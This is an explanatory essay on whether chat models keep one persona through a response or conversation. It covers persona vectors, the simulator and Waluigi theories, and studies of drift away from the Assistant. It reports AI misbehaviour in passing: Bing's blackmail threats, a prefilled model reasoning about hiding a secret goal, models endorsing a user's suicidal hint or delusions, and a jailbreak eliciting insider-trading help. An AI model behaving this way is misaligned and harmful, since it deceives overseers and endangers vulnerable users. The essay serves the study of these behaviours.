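# Does a chat model keep one character through a conversation, or switch in the middle of a response?

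## What would count as one character, and what as a switch?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model (a program that continues text) that its developers have trained further to answer people in conversation. It normally answers in the voice of a polite, well-informed helper. It can also write as a pirate or a hostile lawyer, and it occasionally slips into another voice without being asked. How long a voice lasts matters to people who test these models for safety, because testing a model in its helper voice reveals little about how it behaves as a hostile lawyer. It also matters to people who build monitors for these models, because they must decide how often a monitor should check the model.

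In an invented example, someone asks how to restart a broadband router, and the model writes: "Hold the button on the back for ten seconds and wait for the green light. If it stays red, check the cable. Or don't. Nobody checks the cable. You'll sit on hold for an hour and then blame me." The response is ordinary help through the advice to check the cable, then turns sour.

If a helpful chat model makes a bitter joke about call centres, the text alone could fit three readings. Only the style may have changed, since a helpful person can make such a joke and go on being helpful. The model may be playing a role. If the user had asked earlier for a weary repairman, the sourness would be part of that role, and the helper's values may still govern what the repairman will and won't do. Or the character itself may have changed, in which case the new character holds the user in contempt and would show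 it on other subjects, for instance if the user asked for advice about a sick parent.

A contradiction in the middle of a response may also be a plain malfunction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a response from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the question whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but its answer began by calling the sum incorrect, then reversed itself a line later and apologised. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's best guess is that the model was portraying one character badly, because it had learned both that its character tends to say "No" to simple yes-or-no sums and that its character knows arithmetic. If they are right, a response can contradict itself without any second character, so contradiction alone is poor evidence of a switch.

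### How a character gets into the text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token response therefore takes 300 of these steps, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the same character produces every token.

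Developers first train a base model to predict a very large amount of text. Predicting a novel or a forum argument well requires some grasp of how different people talk and what they want, so the base model learns to continue text in the manner of very many characters. Post-training then uses example conversations and judgements of the model's responses to favour one of them, the helpful default that developers call the Assistant. Under Marks and colleagues' *persona selection model*, post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and both chance and the content of the conversation affect which one appears in a given run.

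A character, or persona, is a recognisable set of traits, values and ways of speaking that shapes what the model writes. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, observe that the field uses "persona" interchangeably with trait, role and character, but do not pursue the point. The philosophers Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe characters as person-like things that at least appear to have stable dispositions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, require a profile of dispositions stable enough to recognise on another occasion and coherent enough to read as a set of beliefs, values and traits. By that standard, the Assistant is a persona but an impression of Charles Darwin is not.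 These definitions all stress dispositions, and one sour sentence is not enough to establish a disposition.

The experiments repeatedly involve activations and the KV cache. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. The KV cache holds results already computed for earlier tokens. The model uses these results when it writes the next token, so something from far back in the text can affect the next word.

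### Three timescales and three levels

A switch is a change of character that lasts and alters how the model would answer other questions. Within a single response, the model may start as one character and finish as another. Over a whole conversation, it may drift, moving away from the Assistant character a little with each turn. A measured trait can also rise and fall from token to token with the wording, but this is only a fluctuation if no lasting change in behaviour follows.

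Philosophers dispute whether anything lasts beyond a single step. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the companion who seems to persist through a chat is an illusion, because each step is a separate processing event and successive steps may run in different data centres. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, as a pattern that makes the exchange easier to predict, and that it can continue when another machine, or even another model, takes over. Their appeal to prediction is useful here even without their larger claim that such a character has a mind. If assuming that the character is the Assistant lets us correctly predict the next ten answers, the Assistant has lasted through those answers in the sense that matters for testing.

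A change can show in a model's text, in its activations, or in how it would answer other questions, and it can show in one of these without the others. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to be various historical figures. The model gave the figure's identity every time they asked. But when they used a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, they found little change in which statements the model represented as true. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, found the opposite mismatch in a model whose activations stayed aligned with an "explorer" direction while its text showed almost no exploration, though they allow that the direction may have been imprecise.

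Disposition takes more work to measure. Sturgeon and colleagues inserted a claim into the model's own turn, objected that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model stood by it. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. Beckmann and Butlin asked a model "who are you?" ten times, then asked it twelve other questions about experience, morality and safety. A second model scored each answer from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully the other character).

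A thought experiment from Marks and colleagues shows why the questions should cover a wide range of topics. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows of events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The denial would read the same in both cases. Asking at that moment about some other event from 2022 would distinguish them, because Alice has no reason to lie about it and Bob doesn't know of it. Researchers should ask such questions in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking them in the original adds text that may change the character.

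### How to make a persona vector and read it

A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that goes with a trait or character. Chen and colleagues introduced the usual recipe in 2025, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues set it out step by step. For rudeness, say, the researcher writes one instruction that elicits rude answers and an opposed one that suppresses them. The model then answers questions under each; in their own study, 20 prompts and 5 phrasings of the instruction give 100 responses per persona. A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards those that fall short on either. For each response that remains, the researcher averages the activations at one chosen layer over all the tokens the model generated. The vector is the difference between the two group means:

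v = (mean activation over responses that show the trait) − (mean activation over responses that do not)

The subtraction removes most of what the two groups share, such as the topic and ordinary grammar, and the averaging reduces the effect of particular words. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses five fixed templates and twelve fixed questions, with one response to each combination and no judge, but still takes the difference of means over response tokens. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) averaged activations in the same way for 275 roles, then subtracted the mean of the roles from the default Assistant's activations to get their axis.

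To test whether such a direction influences the trait or only correlates with it, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it writes. This generally makes the trait stronger in the text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from a base model 0.22% of the way through pre-training could steer the finished chat model, which suggests that post-training uses directions that already exist. Steering can also produce a mixed response without a switch between characters. In *PersonaManifold* (2026), an intervention set partway between a conflict-averse paediatrician and a combative trial lawyer produced a response with two incompatible stances.

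With a vector in hand, one can ask how far the activations at any token lie along it. If a(t) is the list of activations at token t, the projection is

s(t) = (v · a(t)) / |v|

where v · a(t) means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose a model had two numbers per token instead of several thousand, and that rude responses averaged (4, 5) and polite ones (1, 1). Then v = (3, 4) and |v| = √(9 + 16) = 5. A token with activations (2, 1) has a projection of (3×2 + 4×1)/5 = 2, and a token at (4, 7) has (12 + 28)/5 = 8. For comparison, the polite average projects to 1.4 and the rude average to 6.4. Tokens at (5, 0) and (1, 3) both come out at 3 although they are far apart, because the projection ignores everything at right angles to v. A flat line of projections is thus compatible with a large change in some other respect.

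The timescale matters here as well. Imagine three responses of eight tokens each, with these projections on the rudeness vector:

| Pattern | Projection at each token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steady and middling | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Polite, then rude | 1, 2, 1, 2, 6, 7, 6, 7 | 4 |
| Up and down throughout | 1, 7, 2, 6, 1, 7, 2, 6 | 4 |

Lu and colleagues average the projection over each turn, which suits a study of drift but would give all three responses the same score. Herrmann and colleagues compute the projection onto eight vectors at every step. They report a switching rate, which is the share of steps at which the vector with the highest projection differs from the one at the previous step. A high rate need not mean a switch of character, and they say explicitly that their signal does not imply separate agents or voices inside the model. The vector is also derived from averages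 over whole responses, which does not show that the projection means the same thing at a single token, such as a comma. A polite sentence that quotes an insult might well have a high projection for a few tokens.

### Four candidate answers

One possibility is that post-training and the opening instructions fix the character at the start, and later changes of tone are superficial. If so, a researcher could stop a response anywhere, have the model finish it many times, and find the same character in every ending. The model would also give the same kind of answer to unrelated questions inserted at token 10 and at token 500, even if the researcher rewrote part of the text in between.

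Alternatively, the model may begin with a mixture of characters that narrows as text accumulates. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates the answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because no object was fixed in advance. If characters work the same way, endings generated from an early point in a response should vary in character, and those generated from a late point should mostly agree.

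The model might also rebuild its character at every token, with the context keeping the result steady. In normal use, this would look much like a fixed character, apart from small fluctuations in the projections. But if someone changed the earlier text, or only the cached results for it, the very next tokens should come from a different character, whereas a character fixed at the start would persist. This answer is compatible with a narrowing mixture, since repeated endings show how much the text so far leaves open, and edits to the cache show what the model uses to continue it.

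Finally, a model may really switch characters within a response. To show this, a change would have to start partway through one response and carry over to unrelated questions. In the router example, a researcher would make one copy of the conversation that stops after "check the cable" and another that stops after "blame me", then ask the model in each copy for advice about a sick parent. If the model is cold in the later copy, both on this question and on a dozen others, its character has changed. If its answers are equally kind in both copies, the sour sentences were a matter of style.

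Even then the cause would be uncertain. The model might have sampled "Or don't" by chance, and the sour sentences, now part of the context, might have produced the coldness by themselves. We could test this by pasting the same sentences into a response that was going well. If the rest of that response turns just as cold, the text is enough to explain the change. If it stays kind, something in the activations must have differed before the tone changed, and a monitor that reads only the text would have missed it.

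## What does the theory of simulated characters predict?

The idea that a response might begin as a mixture of characters comes from a theory about what language models do, which Shanahan and colleagues credit to janus, a pseudonymous writer who described it in 2022. In this theory, the model and the software that samples from it together form a simulator, and the characters in the text are simulacra. A simulated car salesman wants to sell a car, but the simulator doesn't have that goal. It continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely, whether it is writing the salesman or a suspicious customer.

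Shanahan and colleagues compare a chat model to an actor, but one who improvises the part as the scene goes on instead of studying it beforehand. The developer's opening instructions briefly describe the character, and the conversation then adds to that description or overrides it. They use this account to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened blackmail and professed love in conversations with users in February 2023. Fiction contains many stories about rejected lovers and about AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, and once a conversation starts to resemble such a story, the model becomes more likely to continue it as the story would.

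In Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions, each new reply shrinks the set of objects that the model could still name. If there were 1,000 possible objects and each reply ruled out half of them, ten replies would leave about one, and regenerated answers would then agree. Applying this to characters is only an analogy. The text should reveal a character much sooner than an object, because a character affects the wording of every sentence and not just whether a reply is yes or no. Shanahan and colleagues also mention that a model could easily commit itself by writing the object down in a monologue that the user can't see. Many chat models now reason in writing before they answer, and a choice recorded there would constrain everything after it. Finding out whether models also commit silently, in their activations, requires experiments.

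### The mixture, token by token

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, put the theory into a formula. In simpler notation it is

p(next token | text) = sum over c of p(c | text) × p(next token | text, c)

where c runs over the possible characters. The first factor, p(c | text), is the weight of a character: the probability that this character is the one speaking, given the text so far. The second is the probability that this character would write the token next. The model's prediction is therefore an average of what all the characters would write, in which the likelier characters count for more. After the software draws a token, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

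new weight of c = old weight of c × p(token | text, c) / p(token | text)

A character gains weight if it made the token likelier than the average did.

Suppose that in the router response from earlier, the mixture after "check the cable" is 95% a helper and 5% a cynic who also knows about routers. The next three tokens spell "Or don't", and the cynic is three times as likely as the helper to produce each one. The odds on the cynic start at 1 to 19 and triple with each token, to 3 to 19, 9 to 19 and then 27 to 19. The cynic's weight therefore rises from 5% to 14%, 32% and then 59%. After three tokens, the cynic is the more likely speaker, with no prompting from the user.

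### Why an ideal mixture settles

I chose those three tokens to favour the cynic, so the example doesn't show how often a model would sample a sequence like that on its own.

The prediction depends on the model. Suppose a single character writes the whole text, and the model divides its probability among several candidates for that character. Suppose also that the model is an ideal predictor: it gives each candidate the right probability, it accurately predicts what each would write, and the software samples from exactly the probabilities the model computes.

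If the cynic would write a certain token 30% of the time and the helper 10%, and the cynic's weight is 5%, the model gives that token a probability of 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 11%. If the software draws it, the cynic's weight rises to 0.015/0.11, or 13.6%. In the other 89% of cases, the weight falls to 0.035/0.89, or 3.9%. Averaged over both outcomes, the weight is still 5%. The same holds at every later token, so the cynic's expected weight stays at 5% however long the response runs.

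Multiplying the predictions for successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

p(response) = sum over c of p(c) × p(response | c)

where p(c) is the weight at the start. This is also the probability of the response under a much simpler procedure: pick one character at the outset, with a 5% chance of the cynic, and let it write everything. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* made the same point with strings of zeros and ones. A model that reweighs its characters at every token thus produces finished responses in the same proportions as a model that chooses once and never reconsiders. Reading finished responses cannot tell the two apart. Stopping partway and regenerating the rest can.

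The equivalence also limits how often the cynic's weight can reach 50% at any point in a response. Because the predictor is ideal, the cynic is the speaker in at least half of the responses where this happens. The cynic is the speaker in only 5% of all responses, so its weight can reach 50% in at most 10% of them.

Repeated reversals are rarer still. If the cynic's weight is 80%, the helper's is 20%, and by the same reasoning the helper has at most a 20/80, or one in four, chance of ever reaching 80%. Each further reversal has at most the same chance, so the chance of five in a row is at most 1 in 1,024. Such a mixture therefore settles on one character instead of swinging back and forth. On this account, the character who says "Or don't" also gave the advice about the router, and the remark is late evidence of who was speaking.

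Real conversations break some of these assumptions. The 10% limit covers only text that the model samples, and users can write anything. If a user's message raises the cynic's weight to 40% before the response begins, the limit for that response is 80%. Software also commonly sharpens the probabilities before drawing, which makes likely tokens even likelier. In the example above, squaring and rescaling the probabilities cuts the 11% token to 1.5% and lowers the cynic's expected weight after one draw to 4.1%, so sharpening in this example helps the character that is already ahead.

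### The Waluigi effect

Nardo drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. In the post, Nardo argues that training a model towards a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, and names this effect after Waluigi, the spiteful double of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo's example is a chatbot that denounces croissants on instruction. In novels and on forums, a firm rule often signals that somebody will break it, so the chatbot might be a character who secretly loves croissants and lives under a tyranny. A full description of a good character also contains most of the information needed to describe its opposite, since only the direction of each trait has to change. And stories with a hero tend to include a villain with the opposite traits.

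The mixture therefore contains a "luigi", who is sincere, and a "waluigi", who may be pretending. A good pretender can say anything that the luigi would say, so nothing rules out the waluigi, whereas a single declaration of love for croissants rules out the luigi, who would never make it. Nardo conjectured that waluigis are attractors, meaning states that a conversation enters and does not leave, and that any long enough conversation will end in one. As evidence, the post cites transcripts in which Bing's chatbot turned rude and never became polite again.

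The asymmetry is real, but commenters on the post used a toy case to show that the conclusion does not follow. A luigi always writes one letter, while a waluigi chooses between that letter and another with equal probability. Each starts with a weight of 50%. Every time the usual letter appears, the odds on the luigi double, so after ten in a row the waluigi's weight is 1 in 1,025. The chance that the other letter ever appears never exceeds 50%, however long the text, because the many small increases in the luigi's weight offset the rare, decisive increase in the waluigi's. Nardo accepted that the change is not inevitable, and added that a conversation can fall into other traps, such as repeating one word forever.

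The remaining dispute is about memory. If the model can consult only the last ten letters, the waluigi's weight never falls below 1 in 1,025, and the other letter turns up after about 2,050 more letters on average. With a memory of 100 letters, the wait exceeds 10³⁰ letters, so a modest memory removes the problem in the toy case. A longer memory helps less against a waluigi who seldom slips. If one betrays itself at only one token in a thousand, 1,000 loyal tokens lower its weight only from 50% to 27%. One commenter expects most imperfections in a model to work like a short memory, because many small pieces of evidence are harder to keep track of than one large piece. That seems to be the best remaining argument for the effect, but it depends on how real models add up evidence, which the formula does not specify.

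The Bing transcripts do not show whether the chatbot was an ideal mixture or a forgetful model. People collected them because the chatbot had behaved badly, and an ideal mixture would also stay rude after an unmistakably rude remark. Long conversations that begin politely would be better evidence, because as they get longer, the share that ever turn rude levels off for an ideal mixture but keeps rising for a forgetful model.

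### Text in which the speaker changes

A model learns from documents with a single voice, such as manuals, encyclopaedia articles and most essays, to predict that the character who has written the text so far will continue. It also learns to predict changes of character from other documents. Plays, interviews and forum threads move from one speaker to another, usually with a name or a line break at each change. Web pages also switch to advertisements or pasted quotations with little warning, and in some novels a character turns out to be someone else.

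A predictor trained on such text should allow for a change before every token. If the chance is h in either direction, the weight w of the cynic becomes

w × (1 − h) + (1 − w) × h

before the next token counts as evidence. With h at 0.1%, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, over 500 tokens. It is 10% over 100 tokens and 86% over 2,000. This is unlike the fixed mixture, in which the cynic ends up as the speaker in 5% of responses whatever their length.

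Allowing for changes also makes the model quicker to drop a character. Suppose the cynic starts with a weight of 5%, twenty tokens each favour the helper by three to one, and the tokens after that favour the cynic by as much. The fixed mixture needs 23 of the later tokens before the cynic is the more likely speaker, because they must first cancel all the earlier evidence. The mixture that allows for changes needs six, because the small chance of a change keeps the cynic's weight from falling much below 0.1%, so older evidence stops mattering. In this mixture, the more likely character can keep changing for as long as the text continues.

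In chat transcripts, the speaker changes at the end of every turn and almost never within one, so a model that has learned the format well should expect the same speaker until the turn ends and a new one after that. In 2023 a commenter on Nardo's post predicted that the Waluigi effect would mostly disappear once models trained on many dialogues in which an AI assistant stays helpful and recovers from small slips. The model would learn that assistants, unlike people in novels, do not have a dark side to reveal. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a loop that could supply such text, in which good explanations from ChatGPT pass into papers and blogs that the next model trains on. Bad examples, including reports of Bing's outbursts, enter the training data the same way.

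### What post-training changes

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about the base model, before post-training, so the theory needs an extension to cover chat models. The RLHF Book, a textbook on post-training, quotes a simple extension from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in January 2023 that the trained model "only ever simulates one character", the Assistant. If that were literally true, the Assistant's weight would be 100% and no text could lower it.

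Marks and colleagues make the weaker claim that post-training shifts the characters' weights. In their persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and training raises the weight of any character who would have given the trained response. They use this to explain some odd experimental results. Models trained to write insecure code have later said they want to harm people, which makes sense if the code is evidence of malice. The harmful behavior does not spread beyond coding if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, since complying then shows only obedience. A model trained to use archaic names for birds has said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

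Text within a conversation should work as evidence in the same way, including text in the model's own turn. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI, and reasoned about how to hide it. The inserted phrase had made a scheming AI the most likely author of the next line. The model then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. Either the model had returned to the Assistant character or the schemer was keeping its secret, so the case does not show how long the scheming character lasted.

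The Assistant may be a loose collection of characters. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers built the Assistant from a very thin description, and that models fill the gaps partly with what people write about AI. In a comment on *the void*, nostalgebraist contrasted a character whose refusals seem natural, because we know what he is like, with one who leaves us wondering whether he will go along with a request this time. A thin description should make responses to the same prompt vary, but it need not make the character change within a response, since the opening sentences already narrow down which Assistant is speaking.

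Sometimes the model stops writing as any character. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which models asked to repeat a word many times eventually produced text resembling their training data. They also sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and it replied with what looked like the continuation of a computer program. The mixture therefore has to include programs and web pages as well as people.

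### Does anything besides the Assistant act?

In the simplest version of the theory, only the characters have goals. Marks and colleagues call this the operating system view, because the model runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program. The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is at the other extreme. It holds that the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. The "router" view falls between these, with post-training creating a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. If developers reward a model for holding users' attention, for instance, the router might try one character after another until the user seems engaged, though none of the characters cares about engagement. Marks and colleagues also consider that the model might be like a human actor playing the Assistant, or like a story whose plot changes the Assistant,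 as *Breaking Bad* turns a decent man into a criminal.

These views predict different things about a change in the middle of a response. On the operating system view, the preceding text explains the change, so the same text should produce it elsewhere. A router could replace one whole character with another at a cue where switching had been rewarded in training. If the change is part of a story, questioning the Assistant beforehand would reveal no plan to change, because the Assistant has none. The shoggoth view is the hardest to test, since it predicts that the mask will come off mainly in situations unlike any in training.

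Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. The model treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. The researchers take this as evidence against one extreme, a strong shoggoth, because a model with strong goals of its own would presumably show some sign of them outside chats.

The other observation comes from a coin-toss experiment. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task on heads (a probability problem about dice) and a repugnant one on tails (planning to poison a city's water). The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference appeared across 50 variants with the tasks and the sides of the coin changed, whereas the base model typically gave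 each side about 50%. Prediction alone doesn't explain why the model would favour the task that the Assistant likes. Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that the model has preferences of its own and that the Assistant's traits appear in everything it writes. Under any of these explanations, post-training has changed what the model writes in other voices, so the terms of the mixture are less separate than they appear in the formula.

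### Is the Assistant a role like any other?

According to the theory, the Assistant is a role like any other, and a model can write as the Assistant or as John F. Kennedy depending on the text. Some critics reply that training makes the roles unequal, because the Assistant describes the model far more accurately. A simulated Kennedy cannot telephone his wife or sign a bill, and he would have to wonder why he knows dozens of programming languages, whereas the Assistant finds the users, files and Python interpreter it expects. During reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful actions, the model acts and sees the results, which gives it evidence about what it is. These critics accept that developers can choose many traits freely, such as the name Claude, but they doubt that a model trained on thousands of coding tasks could go on believing that it was president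 in the 1960s.

Defenders of symmetry can cite evidence from the model's internals. Marks and colleagues report that models represent the Assistant with the same features they use for other characters, and cite a study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. The critics find this unsurprising. They argue that a man who came to believe he was Jesus would presumably still use the same brain to represent the world, and that the difference in his brain might be small and in an unexpected place.

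Models' mistakes in describing themselves are better evidence for the defenders. Marks and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have run code on its own laptop, and a Claude model running a vending business, which told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a blue blazer. A human character would say such things, and they suggest that those models had patchy knowledge of themselves. The critics could answer that training had not corrected those particular claims.

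The mixture formula can account for much of the objection. When a Python interpreter returns a result, that is evidence for a character who expected one, so the Assistant gains weight over Kennedy. The formula therefore predicts that a model will return to the Assistant faster when it is using tools than when it is only talking, because talk alone seldom contradicts Kennedy. The critics also make a stronger claim, that training pulls the model toward the Assistant independently of the current text. A researcher could test this by building two conversations, one that supports the Assistant and one that supports Kennedy equally well, then adding equally strong evidence against each character and seeing which one the model drops first.

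### Where the theory makes no definite prediction

The formula does not define the characters. Nardo warned in a comment that the same predictions can be split into characters in more than one way, which could leave the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". For example, one can describe the router response as a helper who gives way to a cynic, or as a single person who is patient for four sentences and then loses his temper. Both descriptions can assign the same probability to every token. In the second, the character stays the same, although the model's answers to other questions might well change. The mathematical result that a mixture settles on one character therefore does not guarantee steady behaviour, because that character's own behaviour may change.

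The theory also doesn't supply the numbers. The starting weight of 5%, the factor of three per token and the 0.1% chance of a change were all invented for the examples, and other values would give a model that never changes character or one that changes every few sentences. The theory makes no predictions about activations either. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the model represents its characters internally, so a persona vector whose projection jumps from token to token would not be evidence for or against their account.

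A researcher has to define the characters in advance to get a definite prediction. For example, two sets of instructions could define a helper and a cynic. The researcher can then measure how likely each token of a response is under each character, and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the cynic is speaking at any point. If this is 59% after "Or don't", and the speaker does not change within a response, then about 59 of every 100 new endings sampled from that point should be the cynic's. A result near 0 or near 100 would mean that the model was using something the calculation left out.

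## How long does the Assistant last over a conversation?

Lu and colleagues measured how quickly three open-weight chat models (Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) leave the Assistant character. They used the Assistant Axis, the direction in activation space that separates the default Assistant from other characters.

### Where the Assistant lies among other characters

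The 275 roles behind the axis ranged from reviewer and consultant to ghost and hive. For each role, the researchers combined five system prompts (opening instructions to the model) with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. One question asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work, since a diplomatic character and an acerbic one would answer it differently. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or did not play it. The researchers averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

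The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main differences among these vectors. It first finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers the most remaining variation, and so on. Four directions covered 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. The leading direction was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant was only 3% of the full range from one end of this direction, but well inside the range on the other leading directions.

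The Assistant Axis is the default Assistant's mean minus the mean of the fully played roles, and it points in a similar direction to this leading component. Lu and colleagues recommend the axis over the component because another model's leading component might represent something else.

Steering along the axis changed how the models described themselves. When the system prompt told Qwen to act as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

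This measure is still only one direction in the model's activations. In ordinary chats, all the role components together explained between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar. Lu and colleagues also think a straight line probably misses part of what defines the Assistant.

### Fifteen turns on four subjects

To see whether the Assistant lasts, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talks about emotional problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. Each subject had 100 conversations, with five invented users and 20 topics for each user. The researchers gave the model under study no system prompt, and they repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

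The models generally stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing. In the therapy and philosophy conversations, all three moved well away from it, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most when discussing AI, and Gemma also drifted somewhat on writing tasks, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. Checklists, technical explanations and requests to edit a text kept the models near the Assistant. They moved away when users disclosed something painful or pressed them to describe what being an AI is like.

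In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen began with careful hedging, but the user kept pushing back. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was telling the user that they were "touching the edges of something real". In another conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and eventually hinted at suicide. Llama endorsed the idea instead of recognising an emergency.

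The users in all these conversations were simulated, and although people inspected the transcripts, real users may behave differently. None of the three models used extended reasoning, either because they weren't trained for it or because the researchers had switched it off, as they did for Qwen. Reasoning in writing before each answer might help a model stay in its role, or might lead it to abandon that role.

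Averaging is a more serious gap in the evidence on when a character changes. Each point on the drift curves is an average over all the tokens of a response, and then over as many as 100 conversations. If every conversation left the Assistant's range abruptly, but at different turns, the average would still decline gradually. The individual conversations do show declines over several turns, which is some evidence that drift is gradual. But each point in those conversations is still an average over a whole response, so the study provides no evidence for or against changes within a response.

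### Does the character have momentum?

Lu and colleagues tested whether the character starts each turn where the previous turn left it, as a gradual slope suggests. They turned about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each message's meaning, and fitted a regression to predict where the next response would lie on the axis. The message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the response's position (R²), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous response.

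An invented example shows why these two figures count against one kind of momentum. Suppose a user asks a how-to question, confides something painful three times, then asks another how-to question. Higher numbers are closer to the Assistant:

| How messages affect the model | How-to | Confession | Confession | Confession | How-to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each message sets the position | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
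| Each message pushes the model from its last position | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If each message sets the model's position, a confession always leads to 2. The change is −6 after a how-to question and 0 after another confession, so the message predicts the position well but the change badly. If each message instead pushes the model from its previous position, a confession always lowers the position by 2. The message then predicts the change well, but the position after a confession could be 6, 4 or 2. The real data fit the first case, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

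They add that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far, which weakens the conclusion more than it may seem to. If the character persisted completely, with every coding conversation staying at 8 and every therapy conversation at 2, a message about code would still predict 8, because it reveals which kind of conversation it came from. The changes from turn to turn would be small and random, so nothing would predict them. The regression results would look much the same as the reported ones. The reported results are hard to reconcile with a steady accumulation of pushes, but they can't show whether the latest message sets the position or the whole conversation holds it in place. Testing that would require putting the same message at the end of different conversations.

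One of the case studies comes closer to such a test. A user's opening message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's projection fell far below the Assistant's range. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, and rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. After Qwen had given enough plain explanations, the projection was back in the Assistant's range, although the original instruction was still in the conversation. Qwen had consistently given unethical information before, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the sampled responses. Ordinary questions had undone much of the jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). The other half of the responses still helped, so a projection in the normal range did not guarantee the Assistant's behaviour.

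In a larger experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether a response's distance from the Assistant predicts later harm. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each exchange with 440 harmful requests, each in a separate copy of the conversation. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these shows that distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon does more harm. The role's instructions also stayed in place for the second turn, so they could have caused both the first response's distance from the Assistant and the later harm, without anything carrying over from the first response.

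Other researchers do report carry-over between turns. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of related questions and recorded whether each answer contained a refusal, a false statement or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They added the probability that a behaviour continues if it was present in the last turn to the probability that it stays absent if it was absent. The sum is 1 if the last turn makes no difference, and it averaged 1.31 across three open-weight models, including one that reasons before answering. Carry-over was strongest for refusals. On one set of unsafe requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after an answer. For false statements, the sum was barely above 1.1.

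Part of this effect may not depend on the earlier conversation. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that couldn't see its earlier answers would still tend to refuse two similar requests for weapons. The effect faded when they shuffled the questions, but shuffling removes both the similarity between neighbours and the coherent history. Comparing the results with answers to the same questions in fresh conversations would separate the two. A model could also refuse twice in a row while its character changed in other ways.

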